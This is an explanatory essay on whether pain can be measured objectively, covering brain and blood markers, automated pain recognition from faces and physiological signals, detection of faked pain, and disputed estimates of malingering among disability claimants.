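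A marker's results can shrink when other researchers test it, as happened with an older one. Spisak, Kincses and colleagues (2020), in *Pain-free resting-state functional brain connectivity predicts individual pain sensitivity*, identified a pattern in resting brain scans that predicted how sensitive to pain people were. When Lin and colleagues applied it to a dataset of 462 people, its correlation with their pain thresholds was −0.03. The correlation was 0.12 for a brain-only version of Lin and colleagues' model in the same people. This dataset couldn't fairly test the full model, which needs spinal data and was trained on heat, whereas the dataset measured sensitivity to cold. The full model's successes therefore all come from much smaller groups. Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Corticospinal Model Offers New Way to Predict Pain* (2026) announces a newer model from the same research group,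 which also outperformed brain-only approaches.

### Blood, bones and genes

Pain might leave clearer traces outside the nervous system. Fillingim, Tanguay-Sabourin and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) investigated this with data from the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million people. They trained models to identify people with various conditions from blood tests, genetics, and images of the brain and bones.

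The markers did fairly well for medical diagnoses associated with pain, such as gout and rheumatoid arthritis, with AUCs from 0.62 to 0.87. For chronic pain that people reported themselves, such as back or knee pain, the AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.62, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. Etienne Vachon-Presseau, who led the work, told the Canadian Dental Association (2025) that the team couldn't find biological measurements that accurately predicted how intense a person's pain was.

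The difference makes sense because gout results from a build-up of uric acid, which a blood test can measure, whereas even visible joint damage is a poor guide to how much pain someone reports.

Adding psychological and social information, such as how well people slept, raised the AUCs for self-reported pain to between 0.71 and 0.92. Some of this improvement may come from people's answering habits, because much of the added information also comes from questionnaires, and someone who tends to choose the gloomier answer will probably do so for both sleep and pain. Biological markers don't benefit from this overlap, so the comparison may make them look less informative than they are, and it doesn't necessarily show that pain depends more on people's lives than on their bodies.

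### An X-ray model that supported patients

In all these studies, researchers judged the marker by how well it matched the report. The choice of criterion matters most when doctors already have a measure they consider objective. Pierson and colleagues examined such a case in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021). Radiologists grade knee X-rays for the severity of osteoarthritis. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. Another is that the grades miss something in the knee.

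Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from knee X-rays how much pain each patient reported. A conventional approach would have trained it to reproduce radiologists' severity grades. When they compared patients with the same severity score, the racial gap in pain shrank by 9% using the radiologists' grades as the score and by 43% using the network's predictions. If Black patients' pain scores were 10 points higher on average, adjusting for the grades would leave a gap of 9.1 points, and adjusting for the predictions would leave 5.7.

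The X-rays therefore seem to contain signs of painful problems that standard grading leaves out. A network trained on the grades would have learned to ignore those signs too. Judging by its scores, many Black patients would have seemed to report more pain than their knees could explain, and a doctor or insurer might have concluded that they were exaggerating. A network trained on reported pain could find support for the patients' accounts in the same X-rays. The choice of what to train on matters in practice because grades can affect who is offered a knee replacement.

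This result needs some care because the network could be biased. If it can infer a patient's race from an X-ray, it could predict more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong in their knees, which would also make the gap seem to disappear. A good safeguard is to check whether the predictions follow pain among patients of the same race. Pierson and colleagues traced the network's success partly to the racial and income diversity of the patients in its training data. More than half of the gap remained unexplained, and a doctor can't use a finding about averages to judge whether one patient's pain rating of 8 is accurate.

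The study is still a strong reason not to assume a signal is neutral just because it comes from a machine or an expert. The radiologists' grades also relied on a human judgment about which X-ray features matter, and patients' reports helped show that this judgment was incomplete.

### Present pain and future pain

In 2017, an IASP task force on brain imaging set out conditions that a marker should meet before anyone relies on it. Broadly, it said researchers should specify the measure completely, so that others can apply it without making new choices, and show how accurate it is for individuals it was not developed on, since a difference between group averages isn't enough. The marker should also work across laboratories, scanners and types of patients.

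These demands are reasonable, but the recent markers meet only some of them. Lee and colleagues tested their models on new sessions, but the models failed on a new person. Lin and colleagues tested theirs on new people, but only a few dozen of them were patients. Bott and colleagues' EEG study had the variety of patients and equipment that the task force wanted, but its models had almost no accuracy for individuals.

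The alternative to using a marker of present pain is to ask the person, "How much does it hurt?" That doesn't work for *future* pain, because someone who feels fine today can't report next year's pain. The reliability bar therefore doesn't apply in the same way to a marker that predicts future pain. Such a marker is useful if it predicts better than cheaper information, such as a questionnaire about mood and earlier pain.

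Drug Discovery News' *Brain biomarkers could improve prediction of chronic pain* describes a promising trial by Chowdhury and colleagues. They gave 150 healthy volunteers jaw-muscle injections that cause pain for up to four weeks, and the volunteers recorded their pain twice a day. The researchers measured *peak alpha frequency*, the speed of the brain's dominant rhythm between 8 and 12 cycles per second. They also measured how easily magnetic pulses over the brain's movement area made the jaw muscle twitch. People with a slower rhythm, and people whose muscle response weakened over the first days, tended to have more pain.

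A model based on these two measures separated people with high and low pain in a test group with an AUC of 0.88. That is far better than the EEG results for chronic pain, but the task was easier. The researchers trained the model on the 80 of the first 100 volunteers whose pain most clearly fit one of the two categories, and could assign only 38 of the 50 test participants to a category. One measure also required a second session five days after the first injection, when the pain had already started, so the full model doesn't predict pain entirely in advance.

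This trial and the 614-person study could both be correct, even though the study found no replicable link between standard EEG features and pain intensity. The speed of a person's brain rhythm might affect how strongly they react to a new injury without showing how much pain they are in after ten years of back trouble.

David Seminowicz, one of the researchers, suggests that people at high risk of chronic pain might decide against optional surgery. The value of such a warning would depend on how common chronic pain is after the operation. Suppose 20% of patients develop it, and the marker performs as well for them as it did in the trial, with a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 79%. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag 175 of the 200 who will develop chronic pain and 168 of the 800 who won't. About half of the people flagged would therefore not develop chronic pain. The warning could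 still help someone considering an operation they don't really need, but it would be a poor reason to refuse surgery to someone who wants it.

Markers could also predict who will respond to a drug. To test this, researchers would randomly assign people with and without the marker to the drug or a placebo, then check whether the drug's advantage over the placebo is larger in those with the marker. Showing that people with the marker improve on the drug isn't enough, because they might have improved without it. Researchers would still measure success by the patients' pain scores.

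Writing for IASP, Robinson is suspicious of the enthusiasm for markers in drug development. He speculates that companies blame patients' reports because it is less depressing than admitting that their drugs don't work well. He imagines a doctor telling a patient who rates his pain an 8 that the MRI clearly shows the treatment is working. A marker used to help choose the drug would avoid this absurdity, since the patient's 8 would be the evidence that the choice was wrong.

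## Reading pain from the face, voice, heart rate and movement

A brain scan requires a hospital visit, but a phone or wristband can record someone all day. Many researchers therefore work on *automated pain assessment*, in which a computer estimates pain from a person's face, voice, movements or physiological signals such as heart rate and sweating. An assistant that doubted the person with the bad back would most likely rely on such a system.

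### From recording to pain score

Subramanian, Cao and colleagues, in *Multimodal Pain Recognition in Postoperative Patients*, describe a system for people recovering from surgery at a California hospital. It works roughly as follows:

1. A wristband measures the patient's pulse and sweating (through skin conductance). Electrodes record the heart's electrical activity and the activity of muscles in the face.
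2. Software filters out electrical interference and noise from movement.
3. The software cuts the recordings into windows of 5.5 or 10 seconds and summarizes each window as a set of numbers, called *features*. Examples are the average heart rate and the number of peaks in skin conductance.
4. Each window gets a *label*, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Here the label comes from the patient's own 0-to-10 rating nearest in time.
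5. A machine-learning model learns which features go with which labels.
6. For a new window, the model outputs a category, either a baseline or one of three levels of pain.

One common feature is *heart rate variability*, which measures how much the time between heartbeats changes. Gaps of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 seconds and three gaps of 0.8 seconds both average 75 beats a minute, but the uneven gaps have higher variability.

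Systems that use a camera usually start from *action units*, the small facial movements listed in the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (Prkachin and Hammal, 2021) cites a review of 37 studies in which a few action units reliably distinguished pain from no pain. People in pain lower their brow, tighten the muscles around their eyes, wrinkle their nose or raise their upper lip, and open their mouth. A widely used index adds up the intensity of such movements. For example, a brow lowered at intensity 3, eyes tightened at 2 and a lip raised at 1 give a score of 6. A trained observer needs about 100 minutes to code one minute of video, so hospitals could hardly use these scores without software.

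Researchers have studied movement and voice less than the face. Prkachin and Hammal mention work by Aung and colleagues, who found that pain goes along with protective movements such as stiffening or reaching for support. A microphone can also pick up groans and changes in how someone speaks.

### What the label makes a system measure

Suppose a camera films someone with a bad back lifting a box. They rate their pain as 8, a nurse watching guesses 4, and their face barely moves, so their facial index is 1. Three systems, one trained on self-reports, one on nurses' guesses and one on facial coding, could give different results for the same video, and each would be correct by the measure it was trained on.

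Many laboratory studies use the strength of the stimulus as the label instead. Gouverneur, Badura and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental and Clinical Physiological Signal Dataset for Automated Pain Recognition*, explain how this works. They slowly heated a plate on each volunteer's forearm to find the pain threshold *T*ₚ, where the heat starts to hurt, and the tolerance *T*ₜ, where it becomes unbearable. They then set four painful temperatures between the two:

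temperature *i* = *T*ₚ + *i* × (*T*ₜ − *T*ₚ) ÷ 4, for *i* = 1, 2, 3, 4

For someone with a threshold of 42 °C and a tolerance of 48 °C, the four temperatures are 43.5, 45, 46.5 and 48 °C.

These labels still depend on self-report, because each volunteer decided what counted as painful and as unbearable. After that, the label stays the same even if 46.5 °C hurts less the eighth time than the first, so a system that detected the decrease in pain would appear to be wrong. Gouverneur and colleagues therefore also had volunteers rate their pain continuously, so that other researchers can train systems on either kind of label.

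Labels from facial coding have the opposite problem, because they can describe the face correctly when the person is not in pain. *Using AI to Detect Pain through Facial Expressions* describes a system by Barua and colleagues that detected "pain" with over 95% accuracy in videos of spontaneous emotional expressions, a collection not designed to study pain. The system had learned to recognize movements that often accompany pain, but people also make those movements for other reasons. In *Pain and Disgust*, Kunz, Peter and colleagues (2013) showed 60 people disgusting pictures and also gave them painful heat. Both produced nearly the same individual facial actions, although their strength and combination differed.

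Even a system that read faces perfectly might disagree with a person's honest pain rating, and neither would have to be wrong. Neuroscience News' *Facial Expressions of Pain Are Linked to Distinct Brain Activity* summarizes research by Picard and Rainville, who found that the brain activity behind facial expressions of pain was largely distinct from the activity behind people's ratings of pain intensity. Prkachin and Hammal also describe evidence that movements around the eyes relate most closely to the sensation of pain, and movements of the brow and upper lip to its unpleasantness.

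### How accurate are these systems?

*Artificial intelligence for pain assessment via facial expression recognition (2015–2025)* (Cascella, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of adults and found accuracies from about 70% to over 90%. Many of the studies were small, and few researchers had tested their systems on data from elsewhere.

At least 11 of the 25 studies used one or both of the same two datasets. UNBC-McMaster has 200 videos of 25 people with shoulder pain, filmed while moving their arms. BioVid has recordings of 87 healthy adults exposed to painful heat. *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models* (Fang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) lists eight datasets of adults, which together contain 467 healthy volunteers and only 47 people with a painful condition. All six datasets of healthy volunteers use the stimulus as a label. *Machine Learning and ECG‐Derived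 Biomarkers for Objective Pain Assessment*, a 2026 study of heart signals, does the same with laboratory heat.

High accuracy can also be misleading. Most video frames in these datasets show no pain, and if 80% of them show none, a system that always outputs "no pain" is 80% accurate. Accuracy also depends on whether the training data included the people the system is tested on. *Automated detection of pain levels using deep feature extraction* compares two studies of newborns by Brahnam and colleagues. Accuracy was 100% when photos of every baby appeared in both the training and test sets, and 90% when the researchers tested on separate images, although the models also differed.

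Nguyen et al. (2025), in *Dual-stream transformer approach for pain assessment using visual-physiological data modeling*, ran a stricter test, evaluating their system on each BioVid volunteer after training it on all the others. Using video, heart and muscle activity and skin conductance, it distinguished no pain from the strongest heat 86.7% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and identified the correct level out of all five 38.2% of the time (guessing would give 20%). An older model that used only skin conductance had scored 84.6% and 36.3%, so the other signals seem to have added little.

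Milder pain was especially hard to detect. In a test with three levels and 17 new people, the system recognized 71% of the clips with the strongest heat but only 21% of those with moderate heat. It did much better on a different dataset, in which people received electrical stimulation, and correctly identified all 288 clips without pain. That perfect result is suspicious because the painless clips come from a baseline recording and rest periods, so the system may have learned to recognize when people are waiting rather than when they are free of pain.

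The results for real patients depend a lot on the kind of pain, and some of the best are for pain after surgery. In the review by Cascella and colleagues, a system by Park and colleagues had an AUC of 0.93 in 155 people after stomach surgery, and did better with faces than with vital signs. A system by Zhang and colleagues identified severe pain after surgery with an AUC of 0.90.

Subramanian and colleagues used the patients' own ratings as the label and report an average accuracy of over 80%, adjusted for some pain levels being rarer than others. But they had usable data from only 20 of their 25 patients, because some moved too much and others wore the wristband on an arm with an intravenous line. Breathing alone generally gave better results than all the signals together. The patients did light physical activities during the recording, so their breathing may partly reflect effort.

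*Classification of elderly pain severity*, a study of 255 people with chronic pain in Thailand, is closer to the back-pain case. Most patients rated their pain and then looked into a smartphone camera for 10 seconds. The best model classified their pain as mild, moderate or severe with 58% accuracy, and the researchers concluded that their method was not robust.

These studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but a plausible explanation is that a burst of heat changes a person's face and sweating within seconds, so the system can compare the moments before and after. Someone who has had back pain for years may have no such moment to compare, and little reason to grimace at a phone. An accuracy of 87% for sudden heat is therefore almost no reason for an assistant to doubt a person who rates their chronic pain an 8.

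### Real and faked expressions

Even if a face is a poor guide to how much pain someone is in, it might still show whether they are pretending. In *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain*, Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee (2009) filmed 26 students who held a forearm in water for a minute at a time. The students first held it in mild water as a baseline, then faked pain in the same water, and finally put their arm in ice water. The faked pain was supposed to convince an expert.

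The researchers showed the videos to 170 untrained students, who guessed correctly whether the pain was real 49% of the time. A computer that measured 20 facial actions was right 88% of the time on people who weren't in its training data. But the comparison favored the computer, because the students had to judge each video as real or faked, while the computer's score is for choosing between a real and a faked recording. An insurer would usually have only one recording, which might contain no faked pain.

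Bartlett, Littlewort and colleagues published a larger study in 2014. University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014) reports that 205 observers at first did no better than chance at telling real pain from faked pain and reached only 55% accuracy after training, while the computer was 85% accurate. The best clue was the mouth, which opened too regularly and with too little variation when people faked. UC San Diego's *computers spot false faces better than people* explains that faked expressions differed in their timing, not in the movement of any single muscle.

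Mark Frank, one of the researchers, says that spontaneous and deliberate expressions start in different parts of the brain and reach the face through different motor systems. This suggests that the computer detects deliberate expressions, which aren't always false. The person with the bad back might be in real pain but wince on purpose to show how much it hurts, because they worry that their doctor isn't paying attention. Conversely, someone whose pain is a 4 could wince involuntarily and then claim an 8. Neither study tested people who were in pain and exaggerated it, which is probably more common than faking pain entirely.

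The order of the 2009 experiment also matters, because the students faked pain before they had felt the ice water and so had to imagine it. Littlewort and colleagues filmed a second group in the reverse order but left it out of the analysis, because faking a pain one has just felt is a different task. Most people who make a false claim about back pain have presumably had back pain before. Alkhouli, Al-Nerabieah and Dashash (2023), in *Analyzing facial action units in children to differentiate genuine and fake pain*, came closer to this situation by asking 300 Syrian children to mimic what they had felt during a dental injection. They compared the facial actions in real and mimicked pain but didn't test whether a system could tell the two apart in a new child.

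No one seems to have independently tested computer detection of faked pain on patients or claimants. The 2026 review *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* still relies on the two ice-water studies to describe how well computers spot it. In IASP's *Decoding Fake Pain*, the pain researcher Katja Wiech worries that a system that learns typical expressions may classify real pain as fake when people express it in an unusual way. Prkachin and Hammal think that the known differences between real and faked expressions are mostly small, and that courtroom uses would be open to abuse and unlikely to prove anything.

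The reliability of a flag also depends on how many claimants are faking. If 100 of 1,000 claimants were faking, a system that correctly classified 85% of each group would flag 85 fakers and 135 honest claimants.

### People who cannot report

A newborn, a deeply sedated patient or someone with advanced dementia may be unable to report pain. The alternative to using these signals is then another person's guess or no assessment.

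Newborns are the easiest of these groups to study because they go through procedures that almost certainly hurt. One widely used dataset has 204 photographs of 26 newborns, some taken as a nurse pricked the baby's heel for a blood sample. Others show the babies at rest, crying for other reasons, or reacting to a puff of air or friction on the skin. Comparing them helps researchers check that a system responds to pain and not just to any distress or surprise. Prkachin and Hammal describe an early study in which the accuracy was 88%.

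Pain after an operation is harder to assess because it has no clear start. Fang and colleagues describe a system by Salekin and colleagues that combined newborns' faces, cries and vital signs to assess their pain after surgery, with 79% accuracy.

In sedated patients, a breathing tube can hide the mouth and the sedative can mask expressions of pain. Cascella, Zarrella and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence strategies for emotion recognition in cancer pain research*, mention covered faces and drugs among the reasons facial systems may do worse outside the laboratory. Heart rate can react when the face doesn't, but it may reflect nociception without pain. A system could therefore miss a sedated patient's pain or report pain that the patient doesn't feel.

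The best-known commercial tool, PainChek, was developed for people with dementia. A carer points a phone or tablet at the person's face for three seconds, and software looks for nine facial signs of pain. The carer then fills in a checklist of 33 other signs, covering the person's voice, movement, behavior, activity and body. Each sign found adds one point. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain and 16 to 42 severe pain (*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*).

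The automated camera analysis can therefore contribute at most 9 of the 42 points, so PainChek is mostly a digital form for recording a carer's observations. If the carer ticked nothing, even the most pained face would count only as mild pain. A person with a blank face could still reach the severe category from the items the carer ticked.

Researchers can't check PainChek against self-reports, so they compare it with other observations. In *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*, Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021) compared it with the Abbey Pain Scale, another checklist that an observer fills in. The 22 participants had moderate to severe dementia and a painful condition. A researcher and a nurse assessed them 302 times, at rest and just after movement, without seeing each other's results.

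Agreement between two checklists is weak evidence that either measures pain, because both could count restlessness from fear or a full bladder as pain. Comparing scores at rest and during movement is a better test, since moving an arthritic hip should hurt more than lying still. Another useful test would be to give some people a painkiller and others a placebo and see whose scores fall, but the painkiller would have to be one that doesn't cause drowsiness, which also reduces restlessness.

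The strongest reason to trust facial expressions as a sign of pain in people with dementia comes from people who can report their pain. According to the review that Prkachin and Hammal cite, the same facial action units distinguish pain from no pain in people with and without cognitive impairment. Prkachin and Hammal also describe a system by Rezaei and colleagues that detected facial expressions of pain about equally well in people with dementia (AUC 0.86) and without it (AUC 0.85). The labels came from facial coding, so this result shows that the software can recognize these expressions. The evidence linking them to pain comes from the earlier research.

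The case for using signals is strongest when people can't report their pain, because there is no self-report to overrule. If PainChek wrongly suggests pain, a carer may check a hip or give an unnecessary painkiller, which has risks. Without a signal, someone who can't ask for help may lie in pain for weeks. But a low score can't rule out pain. Prkachin and Hammal note that many people in pain studies show no visible sign of pain, and that facial expressions tend to appear late, so a grimace should count for more than the lack of one.

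Newer systems target the same groups. In *Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026), the engineer Cori Espelien describes software for infants, people with dementia and patients on breathing tubes. She has not yet tested it in clinics.

### People who can report partly

Many people fall between these groups and the person with the bad back. A four-year-old may know that her ear hurts but not what a pain score of 6 means. A man with moderate dementia may answer clearly in the morning but not at night.

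Subramanian and colleagues cite recovery-room guidelines that recommend a numerical or verbal scale for patients who are awake and coherent enough to use one reliably, and an observer's scale for those who aren't. This is sensible because what a patient can do at the time is a better guide than their diagnosis. *Faces of Pain in Dementia* argues that self-report is often unreliable in advanced dementia, but a dementia diagnosis alone is no reason to stop asking patients about their pain.

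Whether a person can report pain also depends on the question. Someone who can't rate their pain with a number may still be able to answer "Does it hurt now?" or point to where it hurts. An assistant or carer could start with the hardest question the person might manage, move to easier ones, and rephrase a question to check whether the answers agree. They would then use signals such as facial expression only for what the person can't report. If a woman with dementia nods when asked whether she is in pain but can't say how bad it is, her expression might help them estimate the intensity, but they shouldn't use it to dismiss her answer.

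A "no" is less decisive. If she shakes her head but grimaces whenever someone moves her leg, she may have misunderstood the question, or she may only have pain when the leg moves. The carer should ask again during the movement and examine the leg, but shouldn't treat the grimace as proof that she is wrong.

But mixing the two kinds of evidence in training data makes the labels inconsistent. In the Thai study, patients who could rate their pain supplied their own labels, and an assistant scored videos of those who couldn't. "Severe pain" was therefore the patient's own rating in some cases and an observer's judgment in others, and a single model had to learn both.

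### Observers' biases in the labels

Systems that assess pain in people who can't report it are mostly trained on observers' judgments or checked against them, and observers tend to underestimate pain. Bornemann-Cimenti reviews studies showing that the degree of underestimation differs by race and sex. In *Racial biases, facial trustworthiness, and resting heart rate variability*, medical students recognized pain more slowly in Black faces than in white ones, rated it as less intense and were less likely to offer treatment.

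One cause may be an assumption people make before they see any face. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, found that both white and Black Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain. Their later experiments traced this to beliefs about status and hardship more than to race itself. People also don't always favor their own group. *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs* found that Chinese observers rated East Asian faces as showing less pain than other faces, even after the researchers adjusted for how much pain the faces showed.

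A system trained on such ratings can learn the bias. Suppose observers rate the pain of Black patients 1 point too low and that of white patients correctly. A model trained on images of the whole face can use skin color to reproduce the gap. A model that receives only action units has no direct information about skin color, so if the two groups are equally large and move their faces alike, it will rate everyone about half a point too low, which is fairer but still inaccurate. The gap could also return if the software that measures the face works less well on darker skin.

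Better software won't remove bias from the observers' labels, and the usual test won't reveal it. That test measures how closely the model agrees with the same observers, so a model that reproduces their bias will score higher than one that doesn't. *Faces of Pain in Dementia* presents automation as a remedy for observer bias. Automation may help with PainChek's nine facial signs, but a person still scores the other 33.

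There is little direct evidence of how much bias these systems inherit. Prkachin and Hammal wrote in 2021 that nobody had studied how automatic pain detection varies by sex or race. They do describe a related finding by Taati and colleagues. Software that locates points on the face, such as the corners of the mouth, was less accurate for older people with dementia than for those living independently, and retraining it on faces from both groups improved it. Green, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*, have since compared models for men and women, but they used the UNBC-McMaster videos, which include only eight or nine men.

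Training on self-reports avoids the observers' prejudices but introduces other biases. For example, men usually report less pain than women, and Prkachin and Hammal point out that this could reflect either a real difference or a habit of stoicism. When people can speak, researchers can at least compare their reports with other labels, as the knee X-ray study did with radiologists' grades. People with advanced dementia depend most on observers, but they can't give reports to compare with the observers' ratings, so bias in those ratings is hardest to detect.

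## How common is feigned pain, and can it be detected?

People can lie when they report their pain. Suppose the person with the bad back knows they will receive a disability payment only if their pain is severe. They might say 8 when the pain is a 4.

Insurers and governments worry about feigned pain partly because of its cost. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) cites an estimate that malingering by adult disability claimants cost US Social Security about $20 billion in 2011. But any such figure depends on an assumption about how many claimants are malingering, and published estimates for chronic pain range from about 1% to 50%.

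### Malingering and its relatives

Suppose the person's back pain feels like a 6 and they report an 8. If they do this to get money, drugs or time off work, they are *malingering*, which means deliberately feigning or exaggerating symptoms for external gain. But the two extra points could have other causes.

People with *factitious disorder* also produce false symptoms on purpose, but they do it to meet a psychological need, such as being looked after as a patient. Drob, Meehan and Waxman (2009), in *Clinical and Conceptual Problems in the Attribution of Malingering in Forensic Evaluations*, add that these people may be unaware of their motive. Others exaggerate without meaning to. Someone who is frightened or depressed may sincerely choose a higher pain rating, or tick boxes on a questionnaire without reading it closely.

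Some people emphasize their pain because they expect others to disbelieve them. Clarke, Craig and colleagues (2025) write in *The stigmatization of patients with chronic pain due to assessed exaggeration* that these patients want recognition and don't intend to deceive. A patient whose doctor ignored a pain rating of 6 last month might say 8 this month to get the response a 6 should have received. This case is hard to classify because the patient exaggerates deliberately and may get treatment as a result, but does so to make the doctor's belief more accurate.

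A fraudulent claim can include an accurate pain score. *Evaluating Malingering in Contested Injury or Illness* (Aronoff, Mandel and colleagues, 2007) describes "false imputation", in which someone blames a real medical problem on the wrong event. For example, someone might hurt their back in the garden and tell the insurer it happened at work. No measure of pain would expose this lie, because the pain is real.

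Drob and colleagues stress that tests can at best show that someone is feigning, not why. In their experience, people with factitious disorder often score higher on malingering scales than malingerers do. Feigning also doesn't rule out real pain. Someone who reports a pain of 6 as an 8 still has a pain of 6, which may be enough to keep them from working.

### Behavior and physical effort

Most estimates of how common malingering is depend on methods for detecting it. In *You'd Better Believe It*, Tuck, Johnson and Bean (2019) reviewed behavioral signs, tests of physical effort, questionnaires, validity tests and combinations of these. They concluded that clinicians have no reliable way to identify malingering in patients with chronic pain. One reason is that common features of chronic pain, such as fear of movement and a more sensitive nervous system, can affect the results.

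Observers often take behavior such as moaning, sighing and bracing for acting. Smith, Monaci and van den Broek (2025) report in *Noncredible Complaints and Symptom Validity in Patients With Chronic Pain* that research has not reliably linked this behavior to deliberate deception. Tuck's team suggested that it may instead be a habit reinforced by other people's reactions. Doctors also look for *Waddell signs*, responses to an examination that don't fit a simple physical injury, such as back pain when the doctor presses lightly on the top of the head. But Clarke and colleagues argue that doctors shouldn't read much into these signs, because pain without a visible cause often doesn't follow the expected anatomy.

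An older edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed four warning signs of malingering: a legal context, a marked gap between the claimed disability and objective findings, poor cooperation, and antisocial personality disorder. Aronoff and colleagues explain that two of these were enough to suspect malingering. An honest person with chronic back pain who had hired a lawyer could have two, because scans often show little that explains such pain. Aronoff and colleagues cite a finding by the psychologist Richard Rogers that the signs caught only two-thirds of malingerers and wrongly flagged four genuine claimants for each malingerer they caught.

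Clinical intuition isn't much better. Drob and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of lie detection in which psychologists were right 62% of the time and student volunteers 54%. People's confidence in their ability to spot lies had little relation to their accuracy.

In an effort test, the person pushes, lifts or squeezes as hard as they can. One common version measures grip strength several times. The idea is that full effort gives similar readings, such as 30, 31 and 29 kilograms, while someone who is holding back has to guess how hard they squeezed before and might produce 18, 27 and 22. But people in pain also hold back because they expect a hard squeeze to hurt. Clarke and colleagues report that grip tests could not reliably distinguish full effort from partial effort.

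### Questionnaires and memory tests

A *validity test* is a questionnaire or task meant to show whether someone's answers or effort are credible. Many questionnaires flag people who report an unusually large number of symptoms. Smith and colleagues point out that this can mistake severe illness for exaggeration, because the listed symptoms are real. The Personal Problems Questionnaire, which they studied, avoids this by also asking about implausible symptoms, such as whether feeling low affects the person's hearing.

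Other validity tests look like memory tests but are easy enough that most people with real memory problems can pass. Someone who wants to seem disabled may exaggerate and fail. In the Medical Symptom Validity Test, the person sees ten pairs of common words twice, then has to recognize the words immediately and again ten minutes later. A score below 85% on either attempt counts as a failure.

The most convincing result is a score below chance. Suppose a test has 50 questions with two options each. Someone who remembers nothing and guesses will get about 25 right, and has only about a 3% chance of getting 18 or fewer. A much lower score suggests that the person knew many of the right answers and avoided them. But such scores are rare, and most failures are far above chance. Someone with a failing score of 40 out of 50, for example, could have been tired, anxious or heavily medicated.

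Serious illness can also cause people to fail performance validity tests. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* (Roor, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 46 of 64 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder failed. Their scores were related to the severity of their illness, including symptoms such as lack of motivation, so Roor's team treated the group as likely false positives.

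Even a deliberate failure on a memory test is only indirect evidence about pain. Assessors use these tests because many people with chronic pain also complain of poor memory and concentration, and someone who fakes those problems may be faking others. A deliberate failure is reasonable evidence about a person's general honesty, but someone with severe back pain might exaggerate their forgetfulness because they think a doctor will take it more seriously than pain.

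### The Bianchini criteria

In 2005, Kevin Bianchini and two colleagues proposed criteria for combining several kinds of evidence into a judgment of "malingered pain-related disability". They adapted these from criteria for feigned problems with memory and thinking. Darzi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, summarize how researchers have applied them. The person must have an external incentive and meet at least one of four conditions:

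1. They fail a memory or attention test designed or adapted to detect poor effort, and a questionnaire also suggests exaggeration.
2. They score suspiciously low on standard tests of working memory and mental speed, and a questionnaire also suggests exaggeration.
3. They fail one of two validity tests for memory and also score suspiciously low on working memory and mental speed.
4. They score significantly below chance on one of those two validity tests.

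Everyone with a disability claim has an external incentive, so the result depends on the conditions. A person can meet the third or fourth condition without answering any questions about pain, so someone could be classified as malingering pain-related disability entirely because of their performance on tests of memory and thinking.

Clarke and colleagues consider the criteria fallacious. They object that the original version also treats Waddell signs, weak grip and pain that doesn't match a known injury as evidence of malingering, though all of these can occur in honest patients. They add that pain, poor sleep and medication can impair thinking. The criteria have one advantage over any single test, because three of the four conditions require more than one suspicious result. But this may not protect honest people if a single problem, such as exhaustion, could cause all of those results.

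### The dispute over prevalence

The lowest estimates come from a 1999 review by Fishbain and colleagues, who put malingering at 1.25% to 10.4% of people with chronic pain. Clarke and colleagues cite the upper figure but acknowledge that the estimates were inconsistent and that the review found no reliable way to detect malingering.

In 2002, Mittenberg and colleagues published a survey of 131 American neuropsychologists. Smith and colleagues cite it as putting the rate of malingering in chronic pain at 31%, and Drob and colleagues report that respondents suspected malingering in 30% of disability cases but only 8% of ordinary medical cases. These figures are expert opinions, not counts of confirmed malingerers. Greve and colleagues (2009) instead examined the records of chronic pain patients with legal or compensation claims and concluded that 20 to 50% were malingering.

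Estimates of malingering differ partly because they describe different groups. Perhaps 5% of pain clinic patients malinger, compared with 30% of people suing an employer. The rate among claimants is still disputed.

Darzi and colleagues estimated how common exaggeration is by combining 44 studies of 9,794 people who had an *independent medical evaluation*, an examination by a clinician who isn't treating them, usually at the request of an insurer or employer. The rate of exaggeration ranged from 17 to 67%, with a pooled estimate of 35% and a confidence interval of 31 to 39%. The researchers wrote "exaggeration" instead of "malingering" because the studies couldn't establish intent. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low because nobody had formally validated the criteria the studies used to classify people.

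Most of the people in the review had brain injuries, and only 11 of its 46 groups consisted of people with chronic pain. Clarke and colleagues found that the same circle of researchers wrote all the studies of those 11 groups. These researchers almost always used the Bianchini criteria, which some of them had developed, and drew mostly on the records of one psychology practice in the southeastern United States. Almost all the patients had spinal pain after an injury and had been referred for expensive psychological testing, which is unusual. Even if the rate was right for that practice, it might not apply elsewhere.

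Clarke's team also suspects that the review counted some patients several times. Darzi's team says that none of the groups overlapped. But two of the pain studies, with 612 and 328 participants, both describe taking patients from 772 referrals between 1998 and 2003. If all the participants came from the same 772 referrals, at least 168 of them (612 + 328 − 772) must be in both studies.

Counting people twice makes the estimate look more precise than it is and gives one practice too much influence over the result, though it doesn't necessarily make the estimate too high. The problem may extend beyond chronic pain, because Greve or Bianchini co-wrote the studies behind 31 of the 46 groups in the review, including most of the groups with brain injuries. Darzi's team doesn't appear to have published a reply.

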